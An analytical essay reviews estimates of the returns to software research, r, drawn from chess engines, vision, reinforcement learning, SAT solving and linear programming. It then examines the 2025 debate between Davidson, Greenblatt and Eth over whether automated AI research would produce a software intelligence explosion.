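Davidson's r for machine-learning software fell from about 6.7 in the 2021 report to 1.25 in 2023, although both values drew on Besiroglu's data. The fall came from a change of measure and a later adjustment, not from evidence that AI research had become less productive. The 2021 value was based on benchmark performance, which has arbitrary units. Switching to savings in training compute, which the model can multiply directly with spending and hardware efficiency, lowered r to 2.5. Davidson then halved it to 1.25, judging that ImageNet was unusually favourable.

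The 2023 model also no longer centres on the economy-wide estimate. It uses separate values of r for software and for hardware (central value 5.2), while productivity in the rest of the economy grows at a preset rate. Davidson admits that this makes the later growth of factories and robots unrealistically slow, because AI in the model does not speed up research outside computing. He cites the economy-wide r of one third only as a level towards which the returns to hardware research might eventually fall.

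## Chess, vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solving and linear programming (2024)

Davidson took the value of r in his 2023 model from the growth-ratio shortcut because he had only average growth rates. Erdil and colleagues used computer chess, a software field with better records, and estimate an r of about 0.83 for the chess engine Stockfish. Their estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solving and linear programming are all above 1, but much rougher.

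### How the Stockfish data work

Stockfish is an open-source chess program and one of the strongest in existence. Its developers publish how much the program improves and how many tests they run, so anyone estimating the feedback parameter has daily figures for research input and hundreds of measurements of progress.

Progress is first measured in Elo ratings, the standard scale of playing strength in chess. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% of the points in a match. Erdil and colleagues use 255 data points from Stockfish's regression tests, which are matches the developers run to check how much the program has improved. Each match measures the combined effect of all the changes since the previous one.

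A chess program also plays better on a faster computer, so a gain in Elo has an equivalent in compute. Erdil and colleagues convert one into the other with this formula:

gain in software efficiency = exp(Elo gain / 142.987)

An improvement of 99 points then counts as a doubling of efficiency, because the new version should play as well on half the compute as the old version did on all of it. The constant comes from *Useful data*, a page of Stockfish's documentation, which lists a 1% increase in speed as worth 1.43 points in games with a minute per player and a little extra time for each move.

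Research input is the number of tests completed per day on Fishtest, a network of computers that tests each proposed change to Stockfish by playing the altered program against the existing one. For version 15, developers tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200, or about 1.5%. Volunteers donate the computing time, and by version 16 the project could spread its tests over tens of thousands of processor cores.

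Every test therefore uses a developer's idea and some experimental compute. An estimate of r from these tests is close to an all-input r. It does not show what would happen if the number of developers grew while Fishtest stayed the same size.

### Fitting Jones's law

For a stretch of time from t₁ to t₂, Jones's law has an exact solution:

A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = β · θ · (total of E^λ between t₁ and t₂)

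The left side of the equation is progress, rescaled so that each unit is equally hard to achieve, and the right side is the research done over the same period, with the number of tests each day raised to the power λ.

Real progress is irregular, so Erdil and colleagues add chance to the law. They treat A^(−β) · E^λ as the speed of a clock, which runs faster with more tests and slower with higher efficiency. At each tick, efficiency changes by a random amount.

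Erdil and colleagues drew these random amounts from a normal distribution for American productivity, but that would not suit Stockfish. Its efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers introduced NNUE, a small neural network that evaluates positions. Under a normal distribution fitted to the rest of the record, such a large jump would be practically impossible. For Stockfish, they therefore used a family of skewed distributions in which large upward jumps are rare but possible.

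The parameter values that make the recorded history most probable include a λ of 0.392 and a β of 0.476, which give an r of 0.825. Repeating the fit on 100 resampled data sets gives r a standard error of 0.15, so a conventional 95% interval would run from about 0.53 to 1.12. The estimate is below the threshold, but the data do not rule out a value slightly above it.

Unlike the productivity series, this one contains some evidence that research input affects progress. Tests per day did not rise in step with efficiency, so the fit can estimate λ and β separately, with standard errors of 0.079 and 0.066. If tests had no effect on progress, evidence this strong for an effect would turn up only about 0.4% of the time. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the law to the first 80% of the data and used it to predict the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the version with an effect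 of testing as under the version without one. They regard this as only a slight advantage. They chose the 80% cut-off so that the 2020 leap would fall in the first part, because otherwise the comparison would have depended mostly on how well each version predicted the leap.

The direction of cause and effect remains a problem. Volunteers may run more tests when the program seems ripe for improvement, in which case some of the progress attributed to the tests would have happened anyway. The bias could also go the other way. Economists usually address this by finding a factor that affects progress only by changing the amount of research. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a factor but did not find one. They also warn that different assumptions about the random part of the law can change λ, β and r substantially.

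An r of 0.83 implies a slowdown rather than acceleration, but the slowdown is mild because the exponents are so small. If automated AI research had Stockfish's λ and β, and research input grew in proportion to efficiency, each doubling of efficiency would take about 6% longer than the one before. Ten doublings would take about 13 times as long as the first, compared with 10 times as long at r = 1.

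### Why the shortcut gives 2.4

Stockfish's efficiency grew by an average of 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value and well above the threshold at which chess software could drive its own acceleration.

The shortcut works if research grows just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty and keep the pace of progress constant. The fitted exponents imply that Stockfish was far from that balance. At the average rates, 23% more tests a year would raise the pace by about 9% (0.392 × 23%), while growing difficulty would lower it by about 26% (0.476 × 55%), so the underlying pace should have been falling by about 17% a year. With an r of 0.825, 23% annual growth in tests can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year in the long run, and Stockfish was still slowing towards that rate from a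 much faster one.

In a young project, the total research done so far grows much faster than daily effort. A team of constant size doubles its total during its second year, although its daily effort has not grown. The shortcut uses the growth in daily effort, so it overstates the progress from each extra test. Erdil and colleagues show that the error disappears if λ is very large and input keeps rising, because the latest and largest efforts then dominate the total, but at a λ of 0.39, old tests count for almost as much as new ones.

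Luck adds to the error. In one set of fast games in *Useful data*, Stockfish gained 628 points between versions 7 and 15, more than a quarter of them with version 12, which introduced NNUE. The fitted model can treat this leap as a rare event, but an average growth rate includes it without adjustment.

Erdil and colleagues compare the shortcut with a statistical estimate in six cases: American productivity, Stockfish and the four fields below. The shortcut gives the higher value in all six, though the difference is negligible for vision. It still isn't a reliable upper bound, because a recent surge in hiring would lower its value.

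### What an Elo point is worth

The standard error of 0.15 is calculated as if the conversion from Elo to compute were exact, and there are good reasons to doubt that it is. Multiplying all growth in efficiency by a constant multiplies r by the same constant, so the conversion rate affects whether r is above or below 1.

The documentation gives more than one rate for converting speed into Elo. In short games, a 1% increase in speed adds 2.10 points instead of 1.43, so each point represents less compute and r falls to about 0.56. These rates are recommended only for speed-ups below about 5%, and Stockfish's total gain is many times larger. When the developers gave one version eight times as much thinking time in long games, it gained 218 points, or 73 per doubling. At that rate, r rises to about 1.13. These values are simple rescalings of the published estimate, not new fits, but the choice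 of rate alone moves r across nearly the whole 95% interval.

The rate also seems to change between versions. A 20% advantage in thinking time gave version 7 about 38 Elo points and version 15 about 25, at least in very fast games. If an Elo point represents more compute in later versions, a fixed rate understates recent progress. Progress would then seem to slow down more than it did, and the fitted r would be too low.

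A comparison of versions 14 and 17 shows how large the discrepancy can be. In long games, version 17 wins by 164 points from one collection of opening positions and by 72 from another, which the formula would convert into efficiency gains of 3.1-fold and 1.6-fold. But *Useful data* estimates that version 14 would need about 16 times as much thinking time to play on equal terms in long games, and only 6 times as much in short ones. Version 17 appeared after Erdil and colleagues had collected their data, so this comparison does not directly correct their estimate, but it suggests that a single number for software efficiency is a rough summary even in chess, where the records are unusually good.

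### Four fields with one observation each

For each of the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had a single average rate of progress, covering a period of 4 to 21 years. They took these rates from earlier studies and measured research input by using OpenAlex, a database of academic papers, to count the authors who published on each subject.

Each field has only one data point, which is the total gain it achieved given the growth in its number of authors. One observation cannot determine the law's four unknowns (λ, β, the overall pace θ and the size of the random fluctuations), so the estimates use the Bayesian method and the deliberately vague prior described earlier.

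| Field | Years | Time for efficiency to double | Growth in authors, log points per year | r by the shortcut | Median r | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 0.64 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 0.46 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solving | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 0.08 | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
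| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 0.07 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The doubling times and the shortcut values together imply the growth in authors. All four medians are above 1. More than three quarters of the probability lies above 1 for vision and reinforcement learning, and close to half does for linear programming. The interval for SAT solving lies entirely above 1. Epoch AI's summary nevertheless states that r is not statistically significantly above 1 in any of the four fields, which does not fit the published interval for SAT solving.

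The intervals don't include uncertainty in the rate of progress or the number of authors. Each of the four results would change a great deal if Erdil and colleagues had made different but about equally reasonable choices.

**Computer vision.** The nine-month doubling time is Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for training efficiency in image recognition. For the input, Erdil and colleagues counted only researchers with papers that OpenAlex classes as both computer vision and deep learning. Deep learning was a small field in 2012, so this group grew by almost 90% a year. Davidson's figure for vision research was 20% a year. Combining the nine-month doubling with 20% growth gave an r of 4.6, more than three times the 1.45 that the shortcut gives here and well outside the range of 0.82 to 2.42.

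**Reinforcement learning.** Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, compared published training curves for systems that learn to play 57 Atari games. For each system, he found how many frames of play it needed to match the median score of DQN, an influential system from 2015. The lowest frame count halved about every 11 months. When he used later systems' scores as the target, the halving time ranged from 10 to 18 months. With an 18-month halving time, the same growth in the number of authors would give an r of almost exactly 1.

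Progress was also uneven, so a four-year average depends a good deal on its start and end dates. Dorner found only marginal gains in 2016, followed by rapid improvement once researchers had discovered a new family of methods.

**SAT solving.** The Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT) is to determine whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran solvers from around 2000 on a computer from 2019, and solvers from 2016 and 2019 on a computer from 1999. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The best old solver on the new computer solved 93 problems, and the best new solver on the old computer solved 106. Fichte and colleagues concluded that software had contributed at least as much as hardware.

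The SAT solving study did not publish a doubling time, so Erdil and colleagues inferred one by assuming that hardware performance had doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, and that software had matched it. This amounts to a thousandfold gain from each over 20 years. But Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, and a single program does not speed up at the same rate. The next study in this group found that a new computer ran old linear programming software about 20 times faster than a computer from two decades earlier. If hardware helped SAT solvers by a similar amount, and software only matched it, software efficiency doubled every 4.6 years and the shortcut gives about 1.8 instead of 4.2.

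That would very likely remove the only interval that excludes values below 1, since the other three fields have shortcut values of 1.45 to 1.66 and intervals that extend below 1. SAT software may still have done much better than hardware. Counts of solved problems do not measure how many times faster the solvers became.

**Linear programming.** Linear programming is the task of finding the best solution, such as the cheapest delivery plan, when the objective and all the constraints are linear. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared the fastest solver for each problem around 2001 with the fastest in 2020, on the same hardware. The newer solvers were about nine times as fast. Erdil and colleagues spread this gain evenly over 20 years, which gives a doubling in speed every 6.3 years.

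For mixed-integer problems, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, Koch and colleagues found about a 50-fold gain. With the same growth in authors, this would raise the shortcut value from 1.5 to 2.7. Hernandez and Brown report much faster progress on a different set of mixed-integer problems, a doubling every 13 months over 21 years, which would raise the value to almost 9.

Some of the gap comes from the treatment of problems that old solvers could not finish. Koch and colleagues found 149 mixed-integer problems that none of the old solvers could solve within 24 hours, and a ratio of running times is meaningless for these. They point out that they could have obtained any speed-up they liked by adding more such problems and raising the time limit. They left these problems out of the average and say that it therefore considerably understates progress. However, developers have tuned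 the newer solvers to the standard test problems, which makes the measured gain larger than it would be on unfamiliar ones.

### Solver speed and the feedback loop

Solver speed is a runtime measure, like the inference efficiency of an AI model, because a faster solver reaches the same answer with less computation. Stockfish's efficiency is also a runtime measure, because it refers to the compute needed to play at a given strength. The estimates for chess, SAT solving and linear programming therefore fit the step from A to E in the feedback loop without an extra assumption.

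The estimates for vision and reinforcement learning do need one, because they concern training and sample efficiency. Dorner notes that a system may learn from fewer frames because it uses a larger network or goes over each frame several times, both of which take more compute. A gain in sample efficiency could therefore reduce the number of copies a developer can run.

The three runtime estimates use the right kind of measure, but they disagree, with central values of 0.83, 1.08 and 3.54. The resemblance to AI research is also limited to the measure. A faster SAT solver does not invent better SAT solvers, and these records provide no test of whether r would stay the same if the programs had done the research themselves.

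The author counts also leave out experimental compute. Linear programming is the only field here with a hardware measurement that allows a rough correction. Authors grew by about 0.07 log points per year, while the 20-fold gain in computer speed amounts to about 0.15 per year. If compute made up half of research input, total input grew by about 0.11, the same rate as efficiency. The shortcut then gives an all-input r of about 1 instead of 1.5, and a labour-only r of about 0.5. Compute's share in this field may well be lower than half, but any share above about a fifth brings labour-only r below 1.

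### Go

Erdil and colleagues do not estimate r for Go. A 2013 review by Katja Grace, which Dorner cites, found that better hardware accounted for about half of the improvement in several areas, including chess and Go programs. The rest presumably came mostly from software.

To get from there to an r, an estimator would need to know how fast the compute behind Go programs grew, how playing strength in Go responds to compute, and how fast research input grew. Suppose each doubling of compute adds the same number of rating points. If hardware and software contributed equally, software efficiency then grew as fast as compute did. With compute doubling every two years, that is 0.35 log points per year, and the shortcut gives:

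r = 0.35 / growth rate of research input

The estimate would be 3.5 if the input grew by 0.1 a year and 0.7 if it grew by 0.5, so it would depend almost entirely on which people the estimator counted as Go researchers. It would also omit the most important episode, because systems trained by deep reinforcement learning transformed computer Go from 2016, after Grace's review.

### How much weight should chess get?

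In the Epoch AI summary, the researchers say they put more weight on Stockfish than on the other four fields because it has the best data. They describe its r as weak evidence against runaway software progress, if AI research resembles work on chess engines.

There are two reasons to think that Stockfish's r does not carry over to AI. First, Stockfish's developers have a single goal and can quickly and easily test whether a change helps. According to *Useful data*, a change that makes the program 1% faster has nearly an 85% chance of passing a test in long games. An AI laboratory wants progress on many abilities, and it often cannot be sure that a method that works in a small model will work in a large one. This should make extra research effort less productive in AI than in chess. Second, AI research is much broader than the design of one chess program, so its good ideas may take much longer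 to run out. The first difference suggests a lower r for AI and the second a higher one, and there is no obvious way to tell which effect is larger.

Stockfish also draws on work that Fishtest does not record. The network behind the 2020 leap uses technology that researchers developed mostly outside chess, and version 16 uses data from Leela, a separate chess program. Erdil and colleagues give chess as an example of a field where one could count either the people working on the leading programs or everyone working on game-playing software. Author counts also miss work from outside the field being measured. *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that paper counts miss contributions from other fields and those that pass from universities to companies.

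The good data therefore make 0.83 a fairly credible estimate of r for Stockfish, subject to the doubts about Elo, but they do little to show that AI research resembles Stockfish. Vision is much closer to AI research, but its r comes from a single growth rate for the wrong kind of efficiency. A forecaster choosing between the two estimates could not reasonably be very confident in either. Partly for this reason, others re-estimated r for vision and reinforcement learning in 2025.

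The finding about the shortcut probably applies to the other fields better than the value of r does. Like Stockfish, vision and reinforcement learning were young in the years these estimates cover, so their accumulated research may also have grown faster than their yearly research. If so, their true r could be well below the ratio of the two growth rates. The Bayesian medians do little to correct this, because the prior assumes that the steady growth the shortcut relies on is typical.

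Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho do not claim their results show that software could accelerate on its own. In the summary, they note that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex ideas. They add that software progress might be harder without better hardware. Stockfish is an example, because its tests run on donated computers. If experimental compute made up half of the input and stopped growing, the Cobb-Douglas conversion would reduce r from 0.83 for all inputs to about 0.41 for labour alone. Each doubling of efficiency would then take about 21% longer than the last, instead of 6% longer.

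## Forecasters adjust the vision estimate (early 2025)

The vision estimate of about 1.4 measures savings in training compute during years when researchers had more compute every year. A software intelligence explosion would differ on both counts, and in early 2025 forecasters tried to correct for these differences. The most explicit attempt is a public comment by Davidson, posted before two reports he had co-written came out that March from the research organisation Forethought. He nearly triples the estimate, then cuts the result by 70%, which gives a final value of 1.2, close to where he began.

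### Davidson's chain of adjustments

The table lists each step. Its last column shows what the final value would have been if Davidson had skipped only that step.

| Step | Multiplier | r after the step | Basis | Final r without the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured value for vision | | 1.4 | Data | |
| More capable models | 2 | 2.8 | Rough data and judgement | 0.6 |
| Post-training | 1.45 | 4 | Judgement | 0.8 |
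| No growth in experimental compute | 0.75 | 3 | Judgement | 1.6 |
| Fixed scale of hardware | 9/16 | 1.7 | Data, with a judgement about what it shows | 2.1 |
| Steeper diminishing returns by 2030 | 0.7 (a cut of 0.5) | 1.2 | Judgement | 1.7 |

Without either of the upward steps, r would be below 1, so whether Davidson's estimate implies acceleration depends on multipliers that nobody has measured well.

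The largest adjustment accounts for the better models that developers can train when training efficiency rises. Davidson estimates how many doublings of inference efficiency would be as useful as one doubling of training efficiency used to train better models. He reports about 1.7 from toy machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity, and settles on 2 because he gives the experiments more weight. Neither figure comes from observing AI systems doing AI research, so the adjustment relies on analogy.

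Post-training covers the fine-tuning, prompting and supporting software that developers add to a finished base model. OpenAI used such techniques to make its reasoning model o1. Davidson thinks these techniques could matter a lot if they let models think faster, but might also run into steep diminishing returns while the base model stays the same. He guesses a multiplier between 1 and 2.

Davidson then considers experimental compute, which has been growing but would stop growing in a software intelligence explosion. He argues, however, that the most important experiments need about as much compute as training a leading model. Leading models have grown as fast as the supply of compute, so researchers can't run more of these experiments than before. He adds that post-training does not face this problem. He therefore cuts r only from 4 to 3. In the Cobb-Douglas conversion, this cut corresponds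 to a compute share of one quarter if compute and staff grew at the same rate. A share of 0.4 would instead lower r to 2.4 and the final value to just below 1.

More compute also let researchers try methods at unexplored scales, where discoveries may have been easier to make. With hardware fixed, they would have to keep searching at the same scale. Davidson estimates the size of this effect by comparing the two ImageNet trends. OpenAI held the target fixed at AlexNet's accuracy and found a doubling time of 16 months, while the study behind the vision estimate found 9 months. Davidson therefore multiplies 3 by 9/16.

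The direction of this correction is plausible, because some designs help only at large scale. But the two trends are statistically compatible, so the gap could be due to chance or to other differences in method. Davidson also applies the ratio to a running total that already includes his multipliers for capability and post-training, and neither ImageNet study has data on those. Applying the slower trend to the measured value alone would give an r of about 0.8.

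Davidson's last cut uses his assumption that r falls by 0.17 with each tenfold gain in software. He assumes one such gain every two years and calculates that r will fall by 1.02 by 2030, which would require six tenfold gains. At that pace, six gains would take 12 years, and r would fall by only about 0.43 in the five years to 2030. He then reduces the 1.02 to "perhaps" 0.5 because of post-training, but the published comment has the placeholder "[reason]" where the explanation should be. The 0.5 is close to the 0.43 that his assumptions imply, although his stated calculation does not produce it.

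Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted that the decline would be so steady. Based on his understanding of semiconductors, he expected r to stay high for longer and then drop sharply near the limits. Davidson replied that nobody knows how far chips are from their limits, but he guessed that Greenblatt was right if the relevant limit is Landauer's, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. A late drop would leave r in 2030 closer to 1.7 than to 1.2.

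Davidson's range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of 1.2. Probability is spread evenly across it on a logarithmic scale, which puts about 58% above 1. The factor of three is another judgement, but a reasonable one. The credible interval for vision alone spans a factor of about 1.7 each way. If each of the five multipliers could also be wrong by a factor of 1.5, independently of the others, the combined uncertainty would be a factor of about 2.9 each way.

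Davidson had revised his estimates before. In an earlier appendix, which another commenter quoted in the same discussion, he considered efficiency gains alone, found values of r of about 1, 1.5 and 1.6, and gave acceleration a 50-50 chance. Adding capability gains raised his guess for the initial r to about 3, with anything from 0.5 to 6 plausible, and raised his probability of acceleration to about 85%, which he later lowered to 65%. Capability gains also raise r in the later chain, but the three downward steps then bring it back towards 1.

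### Greenblatt's estimate from language models

Davidson posted his chain in reply to Greenblatt, who had put roughly 50% on a "software-only singularity", a term Greenblatt and Mallen use for much the same thing as a software intelligence explosion. For his 50%, Greenblatt also required the process to continue until software had improved more than 500-fold beyond the existing trend, or about five years' worth of progress, which is a stricter test than r > 1. Davidson asked only whether r would exceed 1 when AI first takes over all the research, and he thought that even if it did, the acceleration might not last long.

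Greenblatt started from language models instead of vision. He estimated that their training efficiency grew by a factor of 3 to 4 a year, up from an earlier figure of 3, because DeepSeek-V3 and the new reasoning models seemed to show faster progress. He assumed that research compute grew about as fast as the compute in leading training runs, by a factor of roughly 4 a year.

Greenblatt thought that the number of people working on language models had tripled each year but that their average quality had fallen, so he counted labour as doubling each year. Doubling the number of researchers achieves less than doubling the speed of the existing ones. He therefore raised the factor of 2 to the power 0.7, a discount he took from Davidson's takeoff model, and estimated that labour grew by a factor of 1.6 a year.

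To combine the two inputs, he judged from guesses and some poll questions that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times slower. The base-10 logarithm of 2.5 is 0.4, so he used:

research input = compute^0.4 × labour^0.6

On these figures, research input grows 2.3-fold a year. Greenblatt divided a year's gain in efficiency, 3.5-fold, by that growth to get 1.52, then multiplied by 2^0.6 to represent a doubling of labour. The result is also 2.3. He was asking whether doubling labour would more than double progress, so the threshold is 2 and the result is not a value of r. His central value was above that threshold, which suggested a singularity.

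He also gave a more conservative value of 1.56, below the threshold, assuming that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work 3 times slower. But his formula gives about 2.0 under that assumption, almost exactly at the threshold.

### Putting compute growth in the denominator

Another commenter found a more basic mistake. Greenblatt had divided one year's growth factor by another, and the answer depends on the length of the period. With the same growth rates measured over six months, the method gives 1.9 instead of 2.3 and the verdict flips. The growth-ratio shortcut avoids this by dividing logarithms. With compute growth of 4 times a year in the denominator alongside labour, it gives:

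all-input r = ln 3.5 / (0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6) = 1.25 / 0.84 = 1.5

labour-only r = 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9

Greenblatt accepted the correction. Compute accounts for about two thirds of the denominator, so most of the growth in research input comes from the resource that would stop growing in a software intelligence explosion. If training efficiency grew by a factor of 4 a year instead of 3.5, labour-only r would be 0.99, still just below the threshold.

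These values assume that doubling training efficiency doubles the supply of research labour. Greenblatt's own estimate was slightly higher, with labour growing as training efficiency to the power 1.1. He guessed that doubling training efficiency is about as hard as cutting the cost of running a model by a factor of 2^1.25. A cheaper model can run in more copies, which he discounted with the power of 0.7 as before. It also tends to run faster, by about the cube root of the saving, because a smaller network has fewer layers to go through in sequence. The exponent is then:

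0.7 × 1.25 + 0.3 × (1.25 / 3) = 0.875 + 0.125 = 1.0

Greenblatt added 0.1 because developers could also work directly on speed and on how much useful work a model does per word. He acknowledged that there was little evidence for the 1.25 and considered anything from 0.5 to 2 plausible, which would put the exponent between 0.4 and 1.6 before the extra 0.1. The low end is probably too pessimistic, since developers who found it hard to cut costs would put more effort into quality.

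One participant argued that Greenblatt was overlooking research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments to learn more from each. The best human researchers may have ten times as much of it as very good ones, although their brains hardly differ, so AI systems might improve far beyond the human range. Greenblatt acknowledged that this could raise the exponent to about 1.3. He thought that training models to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments might teach them the skill, but he had no firm view on how large the effect would be.

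Davidson's adjustment for capability was even larger. He thought each doubling of training efficiency yields about two doublings of labour, and Greenblatt got 1.8 by using that figure in the corrected formula. But Davidson meant parallel labour (more researchers), whereas the 1.6 in the formula already includes a discount for working in parallel. Applying the same discount to both sides lowers 1.8 to about 1.3.

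The table shows how much the corrected estimate depends on these choices. Each row starts from 0.9 and changes only the choices listed in that row.

| Change to the corrected estimate | Labour-only r |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 |
| Training efficiency grows 4 times a year | 0.99 |
| Exponent of 1.1 for conversion into labour | 0.99 |
| Exponent of 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Exponent of 2, as Greenblatt applied it | 1.8 |
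| Exponent of 2, discounted for parallel work | 1.3 |
| Number of useful experiments stays constant | 2.7 |

The last row comes from Davidson's objection to counting compute growth at 4 times a year. If an experiment is useful only in proportion to its size relative to the leading models, researchers have gained nothing from the extra compute, because the leading models have grown at the same rate. All the progress would then be due to labour. Davidson took a more moderate view, suggesting that small experiments may keep some of their value as leading models grow, which would put r between 0.9 and 2.7. That range is wider than any plausible error in the estimated growth of training efficiency would produce.

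Davidson also raised two points in the other direction: progress at a fixed scale of hardware may run out sooner, and compute's share of 0.4 may rise as compute becomes scarce. He pointed out that if researchers could think ten billion times faster, only extra compute would help, not extra labour. These points left him more pessimistic than Greenblatt on compute alone, but he still thought that capability gains should raise Greenblatt's overall probability. Greenblatt raised his probability from 50% to about 60%.

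Greenblatt had also considered whether AI researchers would run short of compute for experiments. If a developer used a fifth of its compute to run them, each would have only four times as much compute for experiments as for its own thinking. Better software would then increase the number of researchers and reduce each one's share. He answered that many experiments involve running or adjusting an existing model, and the compute these require falls as fast as the compute required to run a researcher. The compute required to train a new model from scratch falls more slowly, so researchers would have to rely on tests that were ever smaller relative to the leading models. He thought this mattered somewhat but would not prevent several tenfold gains.

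Another objection was that 0.4 is too low for the compute share. People tend to work where extra labour is most productive, so a poll of researchers will mostly reach those in areas that depend less on compute. A higher share would lower labour-only r. With a share of 0.5, for example, the corrected estimate falls from 0.9 to about 0.7.

They also disagreed about λ. Davidson suggested a median of 0.4 and said there was little evidence about it. Greenblatt objected that a λ of 0.4 implies 1,000 researchers would get no more done than one working 16 times as fast, which he found hard to believe. It also implies that 1,000 researchers would match 100 working 2.5 times as fast, which he found reasonable. His own median for changes of that size was about 0.55. He then suspected that they were discussing different quantities, since his number covered only the loss from working in parallel and Davidson's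 might also include the shortage of compute. Davidson was not sure either. If Davidson's number does include the compute shortage, combining it with a separate compute share would count that shortage twice.

### Eth and Davidson's range

Eth and Davidson published their report with Forethought on 26 March 2025. They take the five estimates by Erdil and colleagues, add a sixth for algorithms in general, and use their judgment to set a range based on all six, rather than multiplying to get a single value.

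| Field | r | Limitation for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | Training efficiency only |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | No deep learning in the programs studied |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Sample efficiency |
| SAT solving | 3.5 | Little use of deep learning |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Little use of deep learning |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | Very rough measure of research input |

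The forecasters give the most weight to the vision estimate. They add that a preliminary internal analysis at Epoch AI suggested that r is at least as high for language models.

The forecasters estimated the value for algorithms in general themselves, and they advise readers to be especially sceptical of it. A survey of many classes of algorithm found a median improvement of 28% a year on very large problems. Computer programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States both grew by about 7% a year between 1970 and 2014. Dividing the 28% improvement rate by the 7% growth rate gives 4, or about 3.6 if both rates are converted to log points.

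That estimate is fragile because close to half of the classes hardly improved, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year. The median is therefore near the edge of the stagnant group, and a few more stagnant classes would have brought it close to zero. Programmers and graduates are also a poor measure of research on algorithms, since most never work on it.

Eth and Davidson then make two upward adjustments. One is for post-training, whose gains multiply those from training efficiency and which they think could raise r by up to a factor of 2. They have slightly more evidence for this than Davidson's comment did, because Anthropic had informally estimated that post-training was worth a 3-fold increase in compute each year, about the same as the 2.8-fold gain from better training algorithms. But this adjustment could overstate r if the number of people working on post-training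 grew faster than the number of vision researchers, because the input still counts only vision authors.

The other adjustment, for capabilities that efficiency figures miss, is "plausibly" another factor of 2. Eth and Davidson infer that capability gains matter at least as much as efficiency gains, because developers and users get more excited about better models than about cheaper versions of old ones. This supports an upward adjustment but is little help in estimating its size. They count a capability gain as a doubling if it adds as much to AI systems' research output as a doubling of efficiency would, and they admit that this unit is unclear until AI systems do all the research.

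The forecasters' best guess for r is about 1 to 4. This range is a judgement based on the whole body of evidence, since applying both factors in full to the vision estimate would give 5.6. They defend the range by comparing it with estimates for computer hardware, where Davidson had put r at about 7 in the long run and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. They concede that both values may be too high, because manufacturing experience and larger factories also made chips cheaper. Much hardware research spending pays for experiments rather than labour, so these values are closer to an all-input r than to a labour-only r.

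The same problem applies to software, and Eth and Davidson treat the fixed supply of experimental compute as a major obstacle. They argue that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers could run more experiments on the same hardware. They still halve their range, to about 0.5 to 2. The size of this reduction is again a judgement. It is equivalent to a compute share of one half under Cobb-Douglas, and is larger than the one-quarter reduction Davidson made for the same reason in his comment.

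Another obstacle is that training each new generation of models can take months. If every improvement had to wait for a new training run, progress could not keep accelerating, whatever the value of r. Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms could progressively shorten the runs. That is possible, but a developer who uses a gain in training efficiency to finish sooner cannot also use it to train the more capable model that the upward adjustment for capability assumes.

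Eth and Davidson see no reason to think that the first AI systems able to do all AI research will be close to the physical limits on software. If such systems arrive early, r will also have had less time to fall. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely" if hardware stays constant and people do not intervene, though they are not confident either way.

Like Davidson in the 2023 report, they warn that progress could be fast even if r is below 1. If the first doubling took one month and r were 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. They consider this roughly comparable to the recent annual growth in AI capability from software and hardware combined.

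*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), the other Forethought paper that month, describes r for software as "around 1, and possibly slightly higher" and gives about a 50% chance that software alone would drive accelerating progress. It repeats the value of 1.2 and the range from 0.4 to 3.6, now citing Davidson and Houlden, and also repeats the range from 0.5 to 2. If the probability were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over the narrower range, the chance that r exceeds 1 would be exactly 50%. When the paper adds AI-designed chips to the feedback loop, its probability of acceleration rises to about 75%.

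The comment and the two Forethought papers are not independent of each other, because Davidson worked on all three and each relies mainly on the same measurement of vision. Greenblatt's estimate is more independent, but he said he had eyeballed his growth figures. In the exchange with Davidson, he said that vision has better data but is less relevant than language models, and that outsiders did not know how many people the language model companies employed or what their training runs cost. He wanted Epoch AI to ask the companies for data on staff, experimental compute and algorithmic gains, but doubted they would provide it.

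## Values built into takeoff simulations (2025 to 2026)

A simulation of AI progress needs a value or distribution for r, even when the evidence is poor. Epoch AI, Forethought and the forecasting group AI Futures Project published such simulations in 2025. Epoch AI and Forethought took r from the fields surveyed in 2024 and chose central values of 1.25 and 1.2, respectively. The AI Futures Project first inferred r from a guess about how long human researchers would need for a task. It later replaced r with two other parameters, whose ratio is about 0.8.

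### GATE splits 1.25 into two exponents

Epoch AI's *GATE* (March 2025) is a model of the world economy in which investment in AI automates a growing share of work and the extra output pays for more investment. Software efficiency follows Jones's law, with spending on software research as the input.

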